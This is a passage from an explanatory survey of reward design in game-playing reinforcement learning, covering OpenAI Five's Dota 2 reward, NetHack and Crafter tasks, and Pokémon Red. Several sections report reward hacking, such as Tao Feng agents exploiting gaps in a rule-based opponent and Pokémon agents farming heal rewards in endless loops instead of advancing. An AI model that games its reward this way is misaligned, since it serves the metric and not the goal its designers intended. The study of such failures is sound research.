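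*ForkCast* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. For each candidate movement, one network predicts a compressed version of what the robot's head camera will see, and a second network scores that prediction for progress on the task. The designer doesn't have to choose weights for measurements, but the robot depends on a learned estimate of progress, which may be wrong.

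## Hitpoints, experience and gold in Dota 2

In a fighting game, a designer can reward an agent for changes in its opponent's health as well as its own. Graepel, Herbrich and Gold did this in *Learning to Fight* (2004) for Tao Feng, a martial arts game for the Xbox. Their agent learned by fighting the game's built-in, rule-based opponent. An aggressive reward gave the agent 0.7 for each unit of health the opponent lost and subtracted 0.3 for each unit the agent lost. Another reward, named after the martial art aikido, subtracted 0.5 for each unit either fighter lost. If both fighters lose 10 units, the agent receives 4 under the aggressive reward and −10 under the aikido one.

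The aikido agent learned to sidestep and block until its reward reached zero, the highest possible value. Under the aggressive reward, the result depended on how much the agent explored. An agent that often tried different moves learned after about 30,000 episodes that attacking increased its reward, and went from losing about 1 unit of reward per second to gaining 0.1. An agent that explored less kept choosing defensive moves and still lost 0.2 per second. Some agents found simple repeated patterns of moves that exploited gaps in the opponent's rules. None of the agents could fight more cautiously when badly hurt, because their 15 inputs did not include either fighter's health.

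### The reward for OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and creeps, the weaker computer-controlled units that march towards each base. Gold buys items, experience raises a hero's level, and casting spells uses mana. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

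OpenAI built a bot for one-on-one games in 2017, then an agent called OpenAI Five that controls a whole team of five heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how they trained OpenAI Five with PPO for ten months. A separate copy of the same neural network controls each hero and makes about 20,000 decisions per game. In April 2019 the agent beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting games that the human players abandoned. All these games used only 17 of the 117 heroes and left out a few items.

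The network receives about 16,000 numbers at each step, including every hero's health, mana and level and its own team's gold. OpenAI (2018) reports that an early version received no information about shrapnel zones, areas where projectiles rain down. It still learned to walk out of them because it could see its health falling, but it did not learn to avoid entering them.

These are the rewards that Berner and colleagues list:

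| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Change in the ancient's health | 5 × share of full health | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Whole team |
| Unlocking mega creeps, a stronger kind | 4 | Whole team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Whole team |
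| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Whole team |
| Change in health | 2 × change in health value | One hero |
| Change in mana | 0.75 × share of full mana | One hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | One hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Spending gold without the courier | 0.0006 per unit | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Landing the final blow on a creep | −0.16 | One hero |
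| Killing a friendly creep to deny it to the enemy | 0.15 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | One hero |

Killing an enemy hero has a negative weight because the kill already brings gold and experience, and Berner and colleagues thought the reward for these was too high. A kill that brings 250 gold and 300 experience earns a reward of 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, which the negative weight reduces to 1.5. The penalty for the final blow on a creep works the same way and reduces the total reward for that blow to about 0.4.

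The agent is rewarded for gaining health and mana and penalized for losing them, but for gold it is only rewarded for gains. A penalty for losing gold would penalize a hero for buying items, which is the main use of gold.

Team members wrote the reward at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game. They adjusted it slightly when the game's rules changed, and report that their initial choice of what to reward worked fairly well. They modeled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that the shaping theorem's guarantee does not apply.

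### Adjusting for health, opponents, teammates and time

The reward for health follows a curve. If x is the hero's health as a fraction of its maximum, the value of that health is

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2.

The value of a hero's health is 1 at full health, 0.72 at half health and 0 at death. The reward is twice the change in this value, so a hero loses 0.56 in falling from full health to half and 1.44 in losing the rest, plus a separate penalty of 1 for dying. A small injury reduces the reward about five times as much near death as at full health. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function has a similar curvature, which the fixed goal vectors in Doom lacked. Berner and colleagues set the curve once and never tuned it.

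The program subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Damaging an enemy therefore earns reward, though the table doesn't list it. If an enemy hero at half health dies, it loses 1.44 for the health and 1 for the death, or 2.44 in total, and each hero on the other team gains a fifth of that, 0.49.

OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward to prevent positive-sum situations, in which both teams can collect reward together, for example by leaving each other alone and killing creeps. If every hero collected 1,000 gold this way, each would earn a reward of 6 without the subtraction and zero with it. But a hero that collects 1,000 gold more than the enemies' average still gains 6, so the subtraction does not remove the incentive to collect gold for its own sake.

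The heroes on a team also share their rewards to a degree set by a number called team spirit, written τ:

shared reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average.

At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the team's average reward. Berner and colleagues wanted heroes to act for the team, but a hero learns more easily at first if its reward depends mainly on its own actions. They therefore started training with τ at 0.3 and gradually raised it to 1.

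They tested this choice early in training and measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based on game results. Random play has a rating of 0, and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. Agents with no sharing were the fastest to reach ratings below 125, while agents with τ = 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. The researchers expected full sharing to be best later in training but did not test this.

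When heroes share all their reward, a hero loses none by leaving gold to a teammate who can use it better. OpenAI Five began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes as it improved, as human teams do, but nobody tested whether the shared reward caused this.

The last adjustment compensates for the growing power of the heroes. A hero that struggles to kill one creep early on can later kill many at once, so without the adjustment most of the reward would come late and the agent would learn little about the opening. The program multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes since the game began. The multiplier is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20 and 0.13 after 40. An agent that gets hurt and then heals also loses slightly more reward than it regains, because the multiplier is smaller by the time it heals.

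### The reward for one fight

Suppose a hero enters a fight at full health, 10 minutes into the game. It loses half its health and kills an enemy hero that was at half health, which brings it 250 gold and 300 experience. If nothing else changes for either team, the rewards are:

| Part of the reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Health falls from 100% to 50% | −0.56 |
| 300 experience | +0.60 |
| 250 gold | +1.50 |
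| Adjustment for the kill | −0.60 |
| **The hero's own reward** | **0.94** |
| A fifth of the enemy's loss of 2.44 | +0.49 |
| **Total before time scaling** | **1.43** |
| **Total after multiplying by 0.6** | **0.86** |

The hero receives this amount without sharing. With τ = 0.3, it receives 0.72 and each teammate 0.33. With full sharing, all five receive about 0.4.

The curve matters if the hero is already hurt. If it had fallen from 60% health to 10%, the injury would have subtracted 1.13 instead of 0.56, leaving its own reward at 0.37 instead of 0.94, which is still positive. A hero at 10% health also has less to lose by continuing, because dying immediately reduces its reward by 1.44, compared with 3 for a hero killed at full health.

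Berner and colleagues observed that human players are often cautious with a low-health hero, while OpenAI Five seemed to judge very precisely when an attack was worth the risk. The reward may have contributed to this, but the agent also had long experience of which attacks succeed.

### Training on wins alone

Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, wrote that how impressive the result was depended partly on how OpenAI had defined the reward. The bot's reward included kills and final blows on creeps. OpenAI later trained a version rewarded only according to whether it won or lost. This version learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a time, but it reached a rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for the best bot trained with the full reward.

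Berner and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small scale in the five-on-five game, where ratings are not comparable with those from the one-on-one game. The agent trained only on wins reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat a hand-written program rated about 100, but it learned much more slowly than an agent with the full reward. The version of OpenAI Five that defeated the world champions was rated 254, after far more training. The win-only agent played the opening less effectively but learned to coordinate fights late in the game, when the result came soon enough afterward for it to learn from.

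The two agents also discounted future rewards at different rates. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor γ by its horizon, the game time per step divided by 1 − γ. The horizon was one hour for the win-only agent and 180 seconds for the other. With a 180-second horizon, a win 10 minutes away counts for only about 4% of its value, so an agent trained on wins alone would have had almost nothing to learn from for most of the game. The longer horizon may therefore explain part of the difference in learning speed.

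The experiments show that health, gold and experience rewards made learning faster, but not that an agent needs them to play well. Nobody continued the win-only run to the scale of OpenAI Five, so it is unknown whether it would have caught up.

OpenAI rewarded its one-on-one bot for creep blocking, in which a hero slows its own creeps by standing in their way. A team member later left a two-on-two model training while he was on vacation, and it learned creep blocking without any special reward.

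### Where the reward and winning diverged

OpenAI Five's reward caused some problems. At one stage, all five heroes preferred to stay together in one lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fight anyone who came near. Berner and colleagues explain that this earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources in the other lanes. They responded by assigning heroes to random lanes during training and penalizing them for leaving (the last entry in the table). They later compared training with and without these assignments and found little benefit from them.

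Group fighting also shaped the agent's early style. If the agent gained an early advantage, it won quickly, often in under 20 minutes, but it could not recover if it fell behind. Later versions learned to avoid fights and gather resources when they were losing. Berner and colleagues think the reward function probably influenced the style of play, though they found this hard to analyze rigorously.

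A chance finding during debugging is more direct evidence that an agent can win more often without earning more reward. A team member found that replacing 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. The total reward stayed approximately the same, and the researchers believe this is why training had not found the change. The effect was small, however, and they never learned why zero worked better than other values.

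OpenAI also found a bug that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25. The version with this bug had already beaten amateur teams. In a forum post, *jsevillamol's shortform*, jsevillamol contrasted this with the common view that training amplifies small errors in a goal, but called the example "hardly conclusive". The bug penalized only reaching level 25 and left the rewards for everything before that intact, so it probably did less harm than an error in the reward for gold or health would have. OpenAI compared the buggy code only with a version in which it had fixed several bugs at once, so the effect of this one is unknown.

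### Why the agent still learned to win

The reward for winning is smaller than the reward for destroying one barracks. A lead in gold can also be worth as much as winning the game. A hero that collects 100 more gold per minute than the enemies' average earns a reward of about 10 over 40 minutes, after time scaling and before discounting. The difference between winning and losing is also 10, since the winner receives 5 and the subtraction gives the loser −5.

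Discounting weakens the reward for winning further. With the 180-second horizon, a win 10 minutes away is worth about 0.2. With OpenAI Five's longest horizon, 840 seconds, it is worth about 2.4. For much of the game, the agent learned mainly from the other rewards. The reward for winning dominated only near the end, because by 40 minutes the time scaling had reduced the value of a full health bar from 2 to 0.26.

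Berner and colleagues took a trained agent with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer horizons. Its win rate increased, with diminishing gains up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. A longer horizon makes a distant win count for more, but it does the same for every other delayed reward, so this result does not isolate the effect of the reward for winning. They did not test different weights for that reward.

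A more convincing explanation is that the other rewards mostly track things that help a team win. OpenAI says it based them largely on measures human players use to judge how they are doing. Gold and experience make a hero stronger for the rest of the game, and a team cannot destroy the same tower twice. OpenAI saw its agent give up gold from killing creeps to attack towers, and took this as evidence that the agent was pursuing long-term goals. But destroying even an outer tower gives every hero a reward of 2.25, the same as each would get for earning 375 gold, so the agent may simply have been following the larger reward.

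The zero-sum reward subtracts the other team's reward from each team's own, so two teams that peacefully collect the same amount both end up with zero. This prevents them from earning reward in that particular way without trying to win. Berner and colleagues do not report training without the subtraction, so its effect on behavior remains untested.

Self-play, or training an agent against copies of itself, may also limit one-sided collecting. If one team spends time on gold it does not need, an equally skilled opponent can use that time to destroy its buildings, and the subtraction turns those losses into negative reward. The Tao Feng agents could succeed with repeated patterns because their opponent followed fixed rules. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones, so a trick that worked against only one version would soon stop working.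 OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) credits self-play, given enough computing power, with taking the one-on-one bot from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals within a month. But neither that account nor the 2019 paper compares self-play with training against a fixed opponent under the same reward, so neither shows whether self-play keeps an agent from exploiting the reward.

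The scale of training helped the agent become skilled. In June 2018, it was playing the equivalent of 180 years of games every day. Berner and colleagues tested scale by varying the amount of play in each training update. With eight times as much play per update, the agent reached a rating of 175 in about 2.5 times fewer updates. These tests measured how fast the agent improved, not whether it stayed focused on winning. If the agent had found a flaw in the reward that earned it more than winning did, more training could also have made it better at exploiting that flaw.

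## Health and hunger in NetHack and Crafter

OpenAI Five learned from so many rewards that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. In NetHack, researchers have trained separate agents on food, score, gold and exploration, which makes the rewards easier to compare. Crafter, a smaller survival game, combines a reward for achievements with a small reward for health. Characters in both games can starve, so they have to eat while they explore and fight.

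### Inputs and rewards in NetHack

NetHack is a turn-based game from 1987. The player's character descends through more than 50 dungeon levels to fetch an amulet, then has to escape through five final levels. The program generates new levels for every game. According to *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, a winning game can last up to hundreds of thousands of steps. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a test environment for reinforcement learning.

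The agent receives the map as a grid of symbols, the latest message, the inventory and a list of 25 numbers. The list includes the character's hitpoints and maximum hitpoints, experience level and points, hunger state, gold, score and depth in the dungeon. The hunger entry is probably less precise than the others. The game's code tracks both a nutrition count, which starts at 900, and a status such as "not hungry" (NetHack Wiki, *Source:NetHack 3.6.0/src/eat.c*). If the agent sees only the status, it cannot tell how soon the character will become hungry.

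Küttler and colleagues defined seven tasks, each with its own reward:

| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Score | Increase in the game's score |
| Eat | Increase in nutrition |
| Gold | Amount of gold collected |
| Scout | 1 for each newly discovered map square |
| Staircase | 100 for reaching the stairs down |
| Pet | 100 for reaching the stairs with the character's pet next to it |
| Oracle | 1,000 for reaching the Oracle, a character somewhere on levels 5 to 9 |

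In every task, the agent also loses 0.001 reward for each action that does not advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall. No task directly rewards hitpoints or experience. The score task comes closest, because early in the game the score depends mainly on killing monsters and descending to new levels.

The agent is rewarded for eating but not penalized for getting hungry, and in this task the designers wanted it to repeat that cycle. If hunger were penalized equally, then before discounting, an agent that lived long and ate regularly would earn no more than one that lived briefly and ended equally well fed.

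For their baseline agents, Küttler and colleagues compressed each reward r to tanh(r/100), which levels off at 1. A gain of 100 nutrition in one step becomes 0.76, and a gain of 800 becomes 1.00. Eight gains of 100 therefore add up to a reward of 6.1, although they feed the character no more than a single gain of 800.

### Long lives on the first level

The baseline agents trained for 1 billion steps. These are the averages for the valkyrie, one of four characters the researchers tested, over the last 1,000 episodes:

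| Task | Steps per episode | Experience level | Dungeon level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 1,713 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 75 |
| Oracle | 1,323 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 18 |
| Gold | 1,032 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 245 |
| Score | 908 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 573 |
| Scout | 852 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 331 |

Agents trained to eat lived almost twice as long as those trained on score, but they hardly ever left the first level. Avoiding the deeper levels probably accounts for much of the difference in survival. The Oracle agents also stayed on the first level and survived for 1,323 steps, even though they almost never reached the Oracle and so received almost no reward.

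The eating reward worked less well for the tourist, who starts the game with food. An agent can eat all of it at once for quick reward, but the character may then choke. According to the NetHack wiki on Fandom, a character can choke only if it is already full, and the game does not always give a warning. Tourists trained to eat survived for 423 steps on average, compared with 674 for those trained on the Oracle task, possibly because they overate. Valkyries and wizards had to hunt for their food and gradually learned to do so.

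The score is a better guide to progress, but an imperfect one. In one of the best episodes by a tourist, the agent scored 1,253 points while reaching only dungeon level 4 and experience level 1. A wizard that reached dungeon level 9 and experience level 3 scored only 1,104. The score also counts gold and knowledge about items, among other things, and expert players can win the game while keeping their score as low as possible. Küttler and colleagues still recommend comparing agents by score, because they considered winning out of reach for the foreseeable future. Their best baseline character, the monk, averaged 748 points, while people who win usually score hundreds of thousands or more.

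NetHack produces harder monsters as the player's experience level rises, so a higher level is not always an advantage. The Scout agents got about as deep as the Score agents at a lower experience level, and Küttler and colleagues suggest that avoiding fights helped them survive. Some human players delay gaining levels for the same reason. A reward for levels, like the one in Pokémon Red, would discourage this strategy.

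BotHack, a program with hand-written rules, also farmed experience in NetHack. It repeatedly created and killed black puddings, a type of monster, to gain levels and items. In this case, farming helped with the task because it made the late game much easier. The game's developers later changed the rules to prevent this farming.

Penalizing lost hitpoints could have discouraged useful behavior such as kicking open locked doors. Agents learned to do this in the Staircase task, even though a character that kicks a wall by mistake gets hurt and can die. The penalty for an injury would come immediately, before any benefit from getting through the door.

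Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus report in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* that hand-written programs had a median score more than four times as high as that of neural networks in a 2021 competition.

### Crafter's reward for achievements and health

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it so that researchers could test many abilities without the long training that NetHack needs. The character has levels of health, food, water and rest. It restores the last three by eating cows or fruit, drinking from lakes, and sleeping. If any of those three reaches zero, the character loses health; otherwise its health recovers over time. The character dies when its health reaches zero.

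All four levels appear in the picture the agent receives, below its view of the surrounding map. The agent gets no list of numbers, so it has to learn to read its condition from the pixels. Its reward has two parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First time it unlocks one of 22 achievements in an episode | +1 |
| Each health point lost | −0.1 |
| Each health point regained | +0.1 |

In Crafter, the agent gets no direct reward for changes in food, water or rest. Drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant and waking up are achievements, but the agent is rewarded for each only once per episode. After that, eating increases its total reward only by preventing a later loss of health or by keeping the character alive for further achievements. Under Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward, the agent would be rewarded immediately for every meal it ate while hungry.

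Health has a maximum of 9 points, so an achievement is worth more than a full health bar. Suppose a character starts at full health and has this episode:

| Event | Achievements | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Collects wood, places a table and drinks | +3 | 0 |
| Kills its first zombie and loses 5 health | +1 | −0.5 |
| Recovers | 0 | +0.5 |
| Kills a second zombie and loses 5 health | 0 | −0.5 |
| Recovers | 0 | +0.5 |
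| Starves to death | 0 | −0.9 |
| **Total** | **4** | **−0.9** |

The return is 3.1 before discounting. A character that did the same but avoided both zombies and ended the episode at full health would earn 3.0. Killing one zombie therefore adds slightly more to the return than staying alive, unless the survivor goes on to unlock something else. Hafner added no separate penalty for dying because the agent already loses reward as it loses health, but that loss can never exceed 0.9. An early death lowers the return mainly by preventing the character from unlocking more achievements.

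Killing a second zombie earns no new achievement. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 5 health and regaining it 100 steps later lowers the discounted return by about 0.32. The health reward is small compared with an achievement, but it can determine what the agent does when no new achievement is close.

PyPI's *Minecraft Diamond Env* describes a Minecraft environment with the same kind of reward, which gives 0.01 per health point and 1 for each of 12 milestones. One milestone there is worth 100 health points, compared with 10 in Crafter.

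### What Crafter agents learned

Hafner trained several agents for 1 million steps each and recorded 100 games by human experts. DreamerV2, the strongest agent, learns to predict how the game will develop and plans with those predictions. The table shows how often each player unlocked an achievement. The agents' figures cover the whole of training, including the early episodes:

| Achievement | Random actions | PPO | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
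|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 9.3% | 30.3% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Eat a cow | 0.4% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 89% |
| Wake up | 93.6% | 92.5% | 92.8% | 73% |
| Defeat a zombie | 0.1% | 2.0% | 53.1% | 84% |
| Collect iron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% |

DreamerV2 learned to drink much more reliably than to eat. The high figures for waking up don't show that agents learned to manage their rest, because random actions produced equally high ones. The health reward may not explain the drinking, because an agent rewarded only for finding unfamiliar situations drank in 52.1% of its episodes, more often than PPO. Hafner did not report results for agents rewarded only for achievements, so the effect of the health reward is unknown.

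No agent collected iron, which takes many earlier steps. Hafner warns that an agent may increase its reward by mastering easy achievements and ignoring hard ones. His score therefore gives more weight to rare achievements. Collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of 0% counts about 13 times as much as collecting wood in 95% instead of 90%. Rainbow, an agent based on Q-learning, had a higher average return than PPO (5.0 against 4.2) but a slightly lower score (4.3% against 4.6%). The instructions on the software's page on PyPI, an index of Python packages, are to report the score instead of the reward.

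With 50 million steps of training, DreamerV2 sometimes made iron tools. It also learned to hide from zombies in caves, and it dug its own caves and closed the entrances with stones. In some episodes, it planted many saplings, defended them and ate the fruit. These observations come from individual episodes and have no success rates, but they show that an agent can learn to secure its food supply well ahead of time, although regular meals earn no direct reward. All these results date from 2021 and do not indicate what current agents can do in Crafter.

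### Separate sub-policies for health and score

Hafner added the health reward to the reward for achievements. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) instead trained separate sub-policies for health and score in NetHack. The Health sub-policy's reward is the change in hitpoints, which is negative when hitpoints fall, and the Score sub-policy's reward is the change in the game's score. A third policy, the controller, chooses which sub-policy acts next and for how many steps, up to 128.

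The controller's reward is the change in score while the chosen sub-policy is acting. Healing alone gives the controller no reward, so it has to learn that a healthy character will score more later. The chosen sub-policy has full control for its allotted time, whereas Dulberg and colleagues' learners voted on every move.

Each sub-policy learns as if it were going to stay in control. When the controller switches from Health to Score, the algorithm estimates the rest of the Health sub-policy's return using that sub-policy's own prediction of how much health it would still have gained or lost. If the Score sub-policy then loses 10 hitpoints in a fight, the loss does not lower the return for the earlier healing.

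One neural network represents all three policies, and an extra input indicates which is active. The program can therefore process them together, at 43,000 steps per second. An ordinary agent with one policy ran at 50,000 steps per second, and four earlier systems with sub-policies ran at 55 to 1,200. Henaff and colleagues trained their agent for 30 billion steps, 30 times as many as the 2020 baselines. This training took about two weeks on one graphics processor.

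They compared it with three other agents that had the same amount of training. The first had a single policy rewarded for score, and the second had a single policy rewarded for both score and health. The third had sub-policies and a controller, all rewarded for score alone. The agent with separate rewards did clearly better than these three, which performed about equally well, so neither the health reward nor the sub-policies helped without the other.

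### Why one policy struggled with both rewards

Henaff and colleagues suggest that a health reward discourages a single policy from fighting and exploring. They also tested the agents in ZombieHorde, a small custom level that makes the problem easier to see. The character faces too many zombies to fight at once, but it can retreat to a temple they cannot enter. Each kill earns 20 points, and the character regains about one hitpoint every 10 steps.

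Suppose the agent loses 7 hitpoints at once and then heals for 70 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, the injury and recovery together earn about −2.2 if a hitpoint has the same weight as a point of score, which is small compared with the 20 points for a kill. If a hitpoint has ten times that weight, the total is −22, and losing 7 hitpoints for one kill is no longer worthwhile. The designer needs a weight large enough to encourage healing but small enough to leave fighting attractive. Henaff and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 20 for the single policy. The best was 1, and even then the agent stopped improving at about 5 kills.

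With separate sub-policies, a larger health reward doesn't reduce the Score sub-policy's incentive to fight. The controller decides when to heal, and its reward contains no health term. The agent with separate rewards kept improving beyond the point where the others stopped.

The controller also has the advantage of discounting later points less. In the code that Henaff and colleagues printed, its discount applies once per decision instead of once per step, so a 64-step rest reduces the value of later points by 1% for the controller but by 47% for a single policy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent whose sub-policies learned only from score also had such a controller.

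### How the controller used the Health sub-policy

In 500 test episodes of NetHack, the controller used the Health sub-policy more often when hitpoints were low, and for 96% of its decisions at experience level 1. Under this sub-policy, the agent did not look for monsters but fought those that attacked it. It stayed on the first few dungeon levels, killed weak monsters and gained experience. The controller then switched to the Score sub-policy more often, and the agent went deeper. The 2020 agents trained to eat also stayed near the start, but they had no controller rewarded for score to send them deeper.

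Henaff and colleagues compare this strategy to that of successful human players, who wait until they are strong enough before going deeper. The Scout agents, which descended without gaining many levels, may have benefited from the opposite strategy.

In ZombieHorde, the controller usually chose shorter periods for Score than for Health. According to the researchers, this is because fighting for too long can kill the character, while resting for too long only wastes time.

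### Which parts of the design mattered

Henaff and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. NetHack performance fell when a sub-policy's return no longer stopped at a switch to another sub-policy, and fell further when every sub-policy ran for a fixed 16 steps. In ZombieHorde, adding duplicates of the useful sub-policies made little difference. Adding two irrelevant sub-policies, one for collecting gold and one for exploring, slowed learning, but the agent eventually caught up.

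A further experiment suggests that the health reward was not essential. Henaff and colleagues kept one sub-policy for score and rewarded two others for reaching situations that made them easy to tell apart. In ZombieHorde, this agent learned more slowly but ended up with similar results without any reward for health. A designer who knows that healing matters can save training time by rewarding it, but the agent could also find a useful division of labor without that reward in this small level. They did not report the same test in the full game.

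Separate rewards also worked better for two other NetHack characters, the ranger and the archaeologist. Adding Motif, a reward created with a language model, to the Score sub-policy produced the highest scores. Henaff and colleagues call this a new best result on the Score task in the 2026 conference version of their paper. The agent without Motif was still improving after 30 billion steps.

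## Hitpoints and levels in Pokémon Red

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train an agent to play the game. The agent saw the hitpoints and level of every Pokémon in its team, and it earned reward for healing them and for raising their levels. Its reward lacked two safeguards found in Crafter, where regaining a full health bar is worth less than one achievement and the agent loses reward for every health point it loses. Pleines, Addis and colleagues then removed the rewards one at a time to see what each contributed.

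In Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996, the player leads a party of up to six creatures called Pokémon, which fight wild Pokémon and other trainers' teams. A Pokémon faints when its hitpoints reach zero, and the player can restore it at a Pokémon Center. If the whole party faints, the player "blacks out" and continues from the last Pokémon Center visited, or from home in Pallet Town if there was none. Defeating an opponent gives experience to the Pokémon that took part and are still conscious. Enough experience raises a Pokémon's level, which makes it stronger.

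Pleines and colleagues used roughly the first fifth of the game. The agent starts near Pallet Town with Squirtle, a water Pokémon with an advantage over the first gym leader, Brock. After beating him, it has to cross a cave called Mt. Moon to reach Cerulean City. There it can fight the second gym leader, Misty, and complete a quest for a character named Bill, which opens the way to the next city.

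### What the agent sees and what earns reward

The agent receives a small grayscale image of the screen, the two previous images, and a map of nearby squares it has already visited. It also receives a list of numbers that gives the current hitpoints and level of each Pokémon in the party and shows which story events the agent has completed. The list doesn't include the Pokémon's species, moves or other attributes. At each step, the agent presses one of seven buttons.

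The reward has four parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning an important trainer battle or completing a step in the story | 2 |
| Visiting a new place in the episode | 0.005 |
| Regaining hitpoints | 2.5 × fraction of the Pokémon's maximum |
| Gaining a level, while the party's levels add up to 22 or less | 0.5 |
| Gaining a level above that total | 0.125 |

The last two rows describe one formula. If L is the sum of the party's levels, the level reward is

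0.5 × min(L, 22 + (L − 22)/4).

Pleines and colleagues chose 22 as a reasonable total level for a party fighting Misty. Each level beyond 22 earns a quarter as much reward, to discourage the agent from repeatedly fighting wild Pokémon. They also wanted to encourage the agent to catch new Pokémon, and a catch adds all of the new Pokémon's levels to the total at once. For example, catching a level-5 Pokémon when the party's total is 12 earns a reward of 2.5.

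The formula gives a total, but Pleines and colleagues do not state whether the agent receives that total at every step or only the change in it. They mention that choosing the first Pokémon immediately brings a level reward, which suggests that the agent receives the change. The sizes of the rewards also suggest this. If the agent received the total at every step, a single level-6 Squirtle would earn 3 per step, or about 30,000 in the shortest possible episode, while 50 story events would earn 100. Removing a reward that large would probably have changed the agent's behavior far more than it did.

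### The value of a heal

The agent earns 2.5 for restoring one Pokémon from zero to full hitpoints. This is more than it earns for a story event, and as much as for gaining five early levels, gaining 20 later levels or visiting 500 new places. Restoring a full party of six earns 15, more than seven story events.

Because the reward counts only gains, the agent isn't penalized for the injury that precedes healing. There is also no penalty for fainting or blacking out, apart from the time the agent needs to walk back. Suppose Squirtle loses 60% of its hitpoints in a trainer battle, wins and then heals. The agent earns 2 for the event and 1.5 for the healing. If Squirtle wins without losing any hitpoints, the agent earns only the 2.

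Other designers have weighted hitpoints and victory very differently. *Reinforcement learning with the OpenAI Gym wrapper*, part of the documentation for poke-env, a library that covers only Pokémon battles, gives an example in which hitpoints have a weight of 1, a fainted Pokémon 2 and victory 30.

Discounting again favors a repeated cycle over a distant goal. With the discount factor of 0.997, regaining a quarter of a Pokémon's hitpoints every 50 steps forever has a discounted value of about 3.9 at the start, while a story event 333 steps away has a value of 0.74.

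Only the length of the episode limits how often the agent can heal. An episode lasts 10,240 steps, plus 2,048 for each event completed, so an agent that completes a few events before it starts to farm has more time to farm.

### The healing loop

The heal reward had the worst effect when Pleines and colleagues gave the agent Bulbasaur instead of Squirtle. Bulbasaur can use Leech Seed, which drains an opponent's hitpoints and restores its own. Zubats, the wild bats in Mt. Moon, have a similar move called Leech Life. When the two fight, they drain each other, so the battle hardly ever ends and Bulbasaur keeps healing. When Bulbasaur is about to faint, the agent takes it to a Pokémon Center and earns another heal reward there.

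These agents healed an average of 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the baseline agents, which started with Squirtle. They reached Mt. Moon in 94% of episodes but never reached Cerulean City. They completed about 30 events per episode, for a reward of about 61. If the average heal restored more than 6% of Bulbasaur's hitpoints, healing earned them more reward than all the events combined.

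The bend in the level reward was meant to discourage repeated wild battles, but it reduces only the reward for levels. An agent still earns reward from a wild battle that keeps restoring hitpoints, even if no Pokémon gains a level. Despite all their fighting, the Bulbasaur agents' strongest Pokémon averaged only level 21, against 28 for the baseline. This is probably because a Pokémon gains experience only when its opponent faints, and these battles were nearly endless.

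In each of three other groups of agents, at least one of the five training runs learned a loop of fighting wild Pokémon near Pallet Town and returning to the player's mother, who heals the party. One group started with Charmander, a fire Pokémon, another chose its own first Pokémon, and the third had a network with memory. All three groups beat Brock in less than 80% of episodes, while the baseline agents beat him in 99%.

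A high number of heals does not prove that an agent is farming. Pleines and colleagues also recorded 30 games by skilled people, who completed every milestone and healed 23 times on average, more than the baseline agents did. Another group of agents started with Squirtle and played with faster text and no battle animations. They healed 48 times on average and reached Cerulean City in 93% of episodes, more often than any other agents. The standard deviation across that group's five runs was 67 heals, so the agents probably healed heavily in one or two runs and not in the rest.

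### Training without the heal reward

Pleines and colleagues retrained five groups of agents without the heal reward, with five runs in each group. The table shows the share of episodes in which they reached each goal with the reward and without it:

| Starting conditions | Beat Brock: with / without | Reached Cerulean City: with / without | Beat Misty: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle (baseline) | 99% / 99% | 85% / 91% | 27% / 7% |
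| Squirtle, faster text | 98% / 97% | 93% / 73% | 33% / 12% |
| Charmander | 69% / 94% | 53% / 88% | 2% / 0% |
| Bulbasaur | 95% / 97% | 0% / 26% | 0% / 0% |
| Agent chooses | 79% / 97% | 75% / 45% | 29% / 1% |

With Bulbasaur, removing the reward cut heals from 399 to 9 per episode, and the agents began to reach Cerulean City. The Charmander agents also got further on average, probably because none of their runs now settled into the loop near home.

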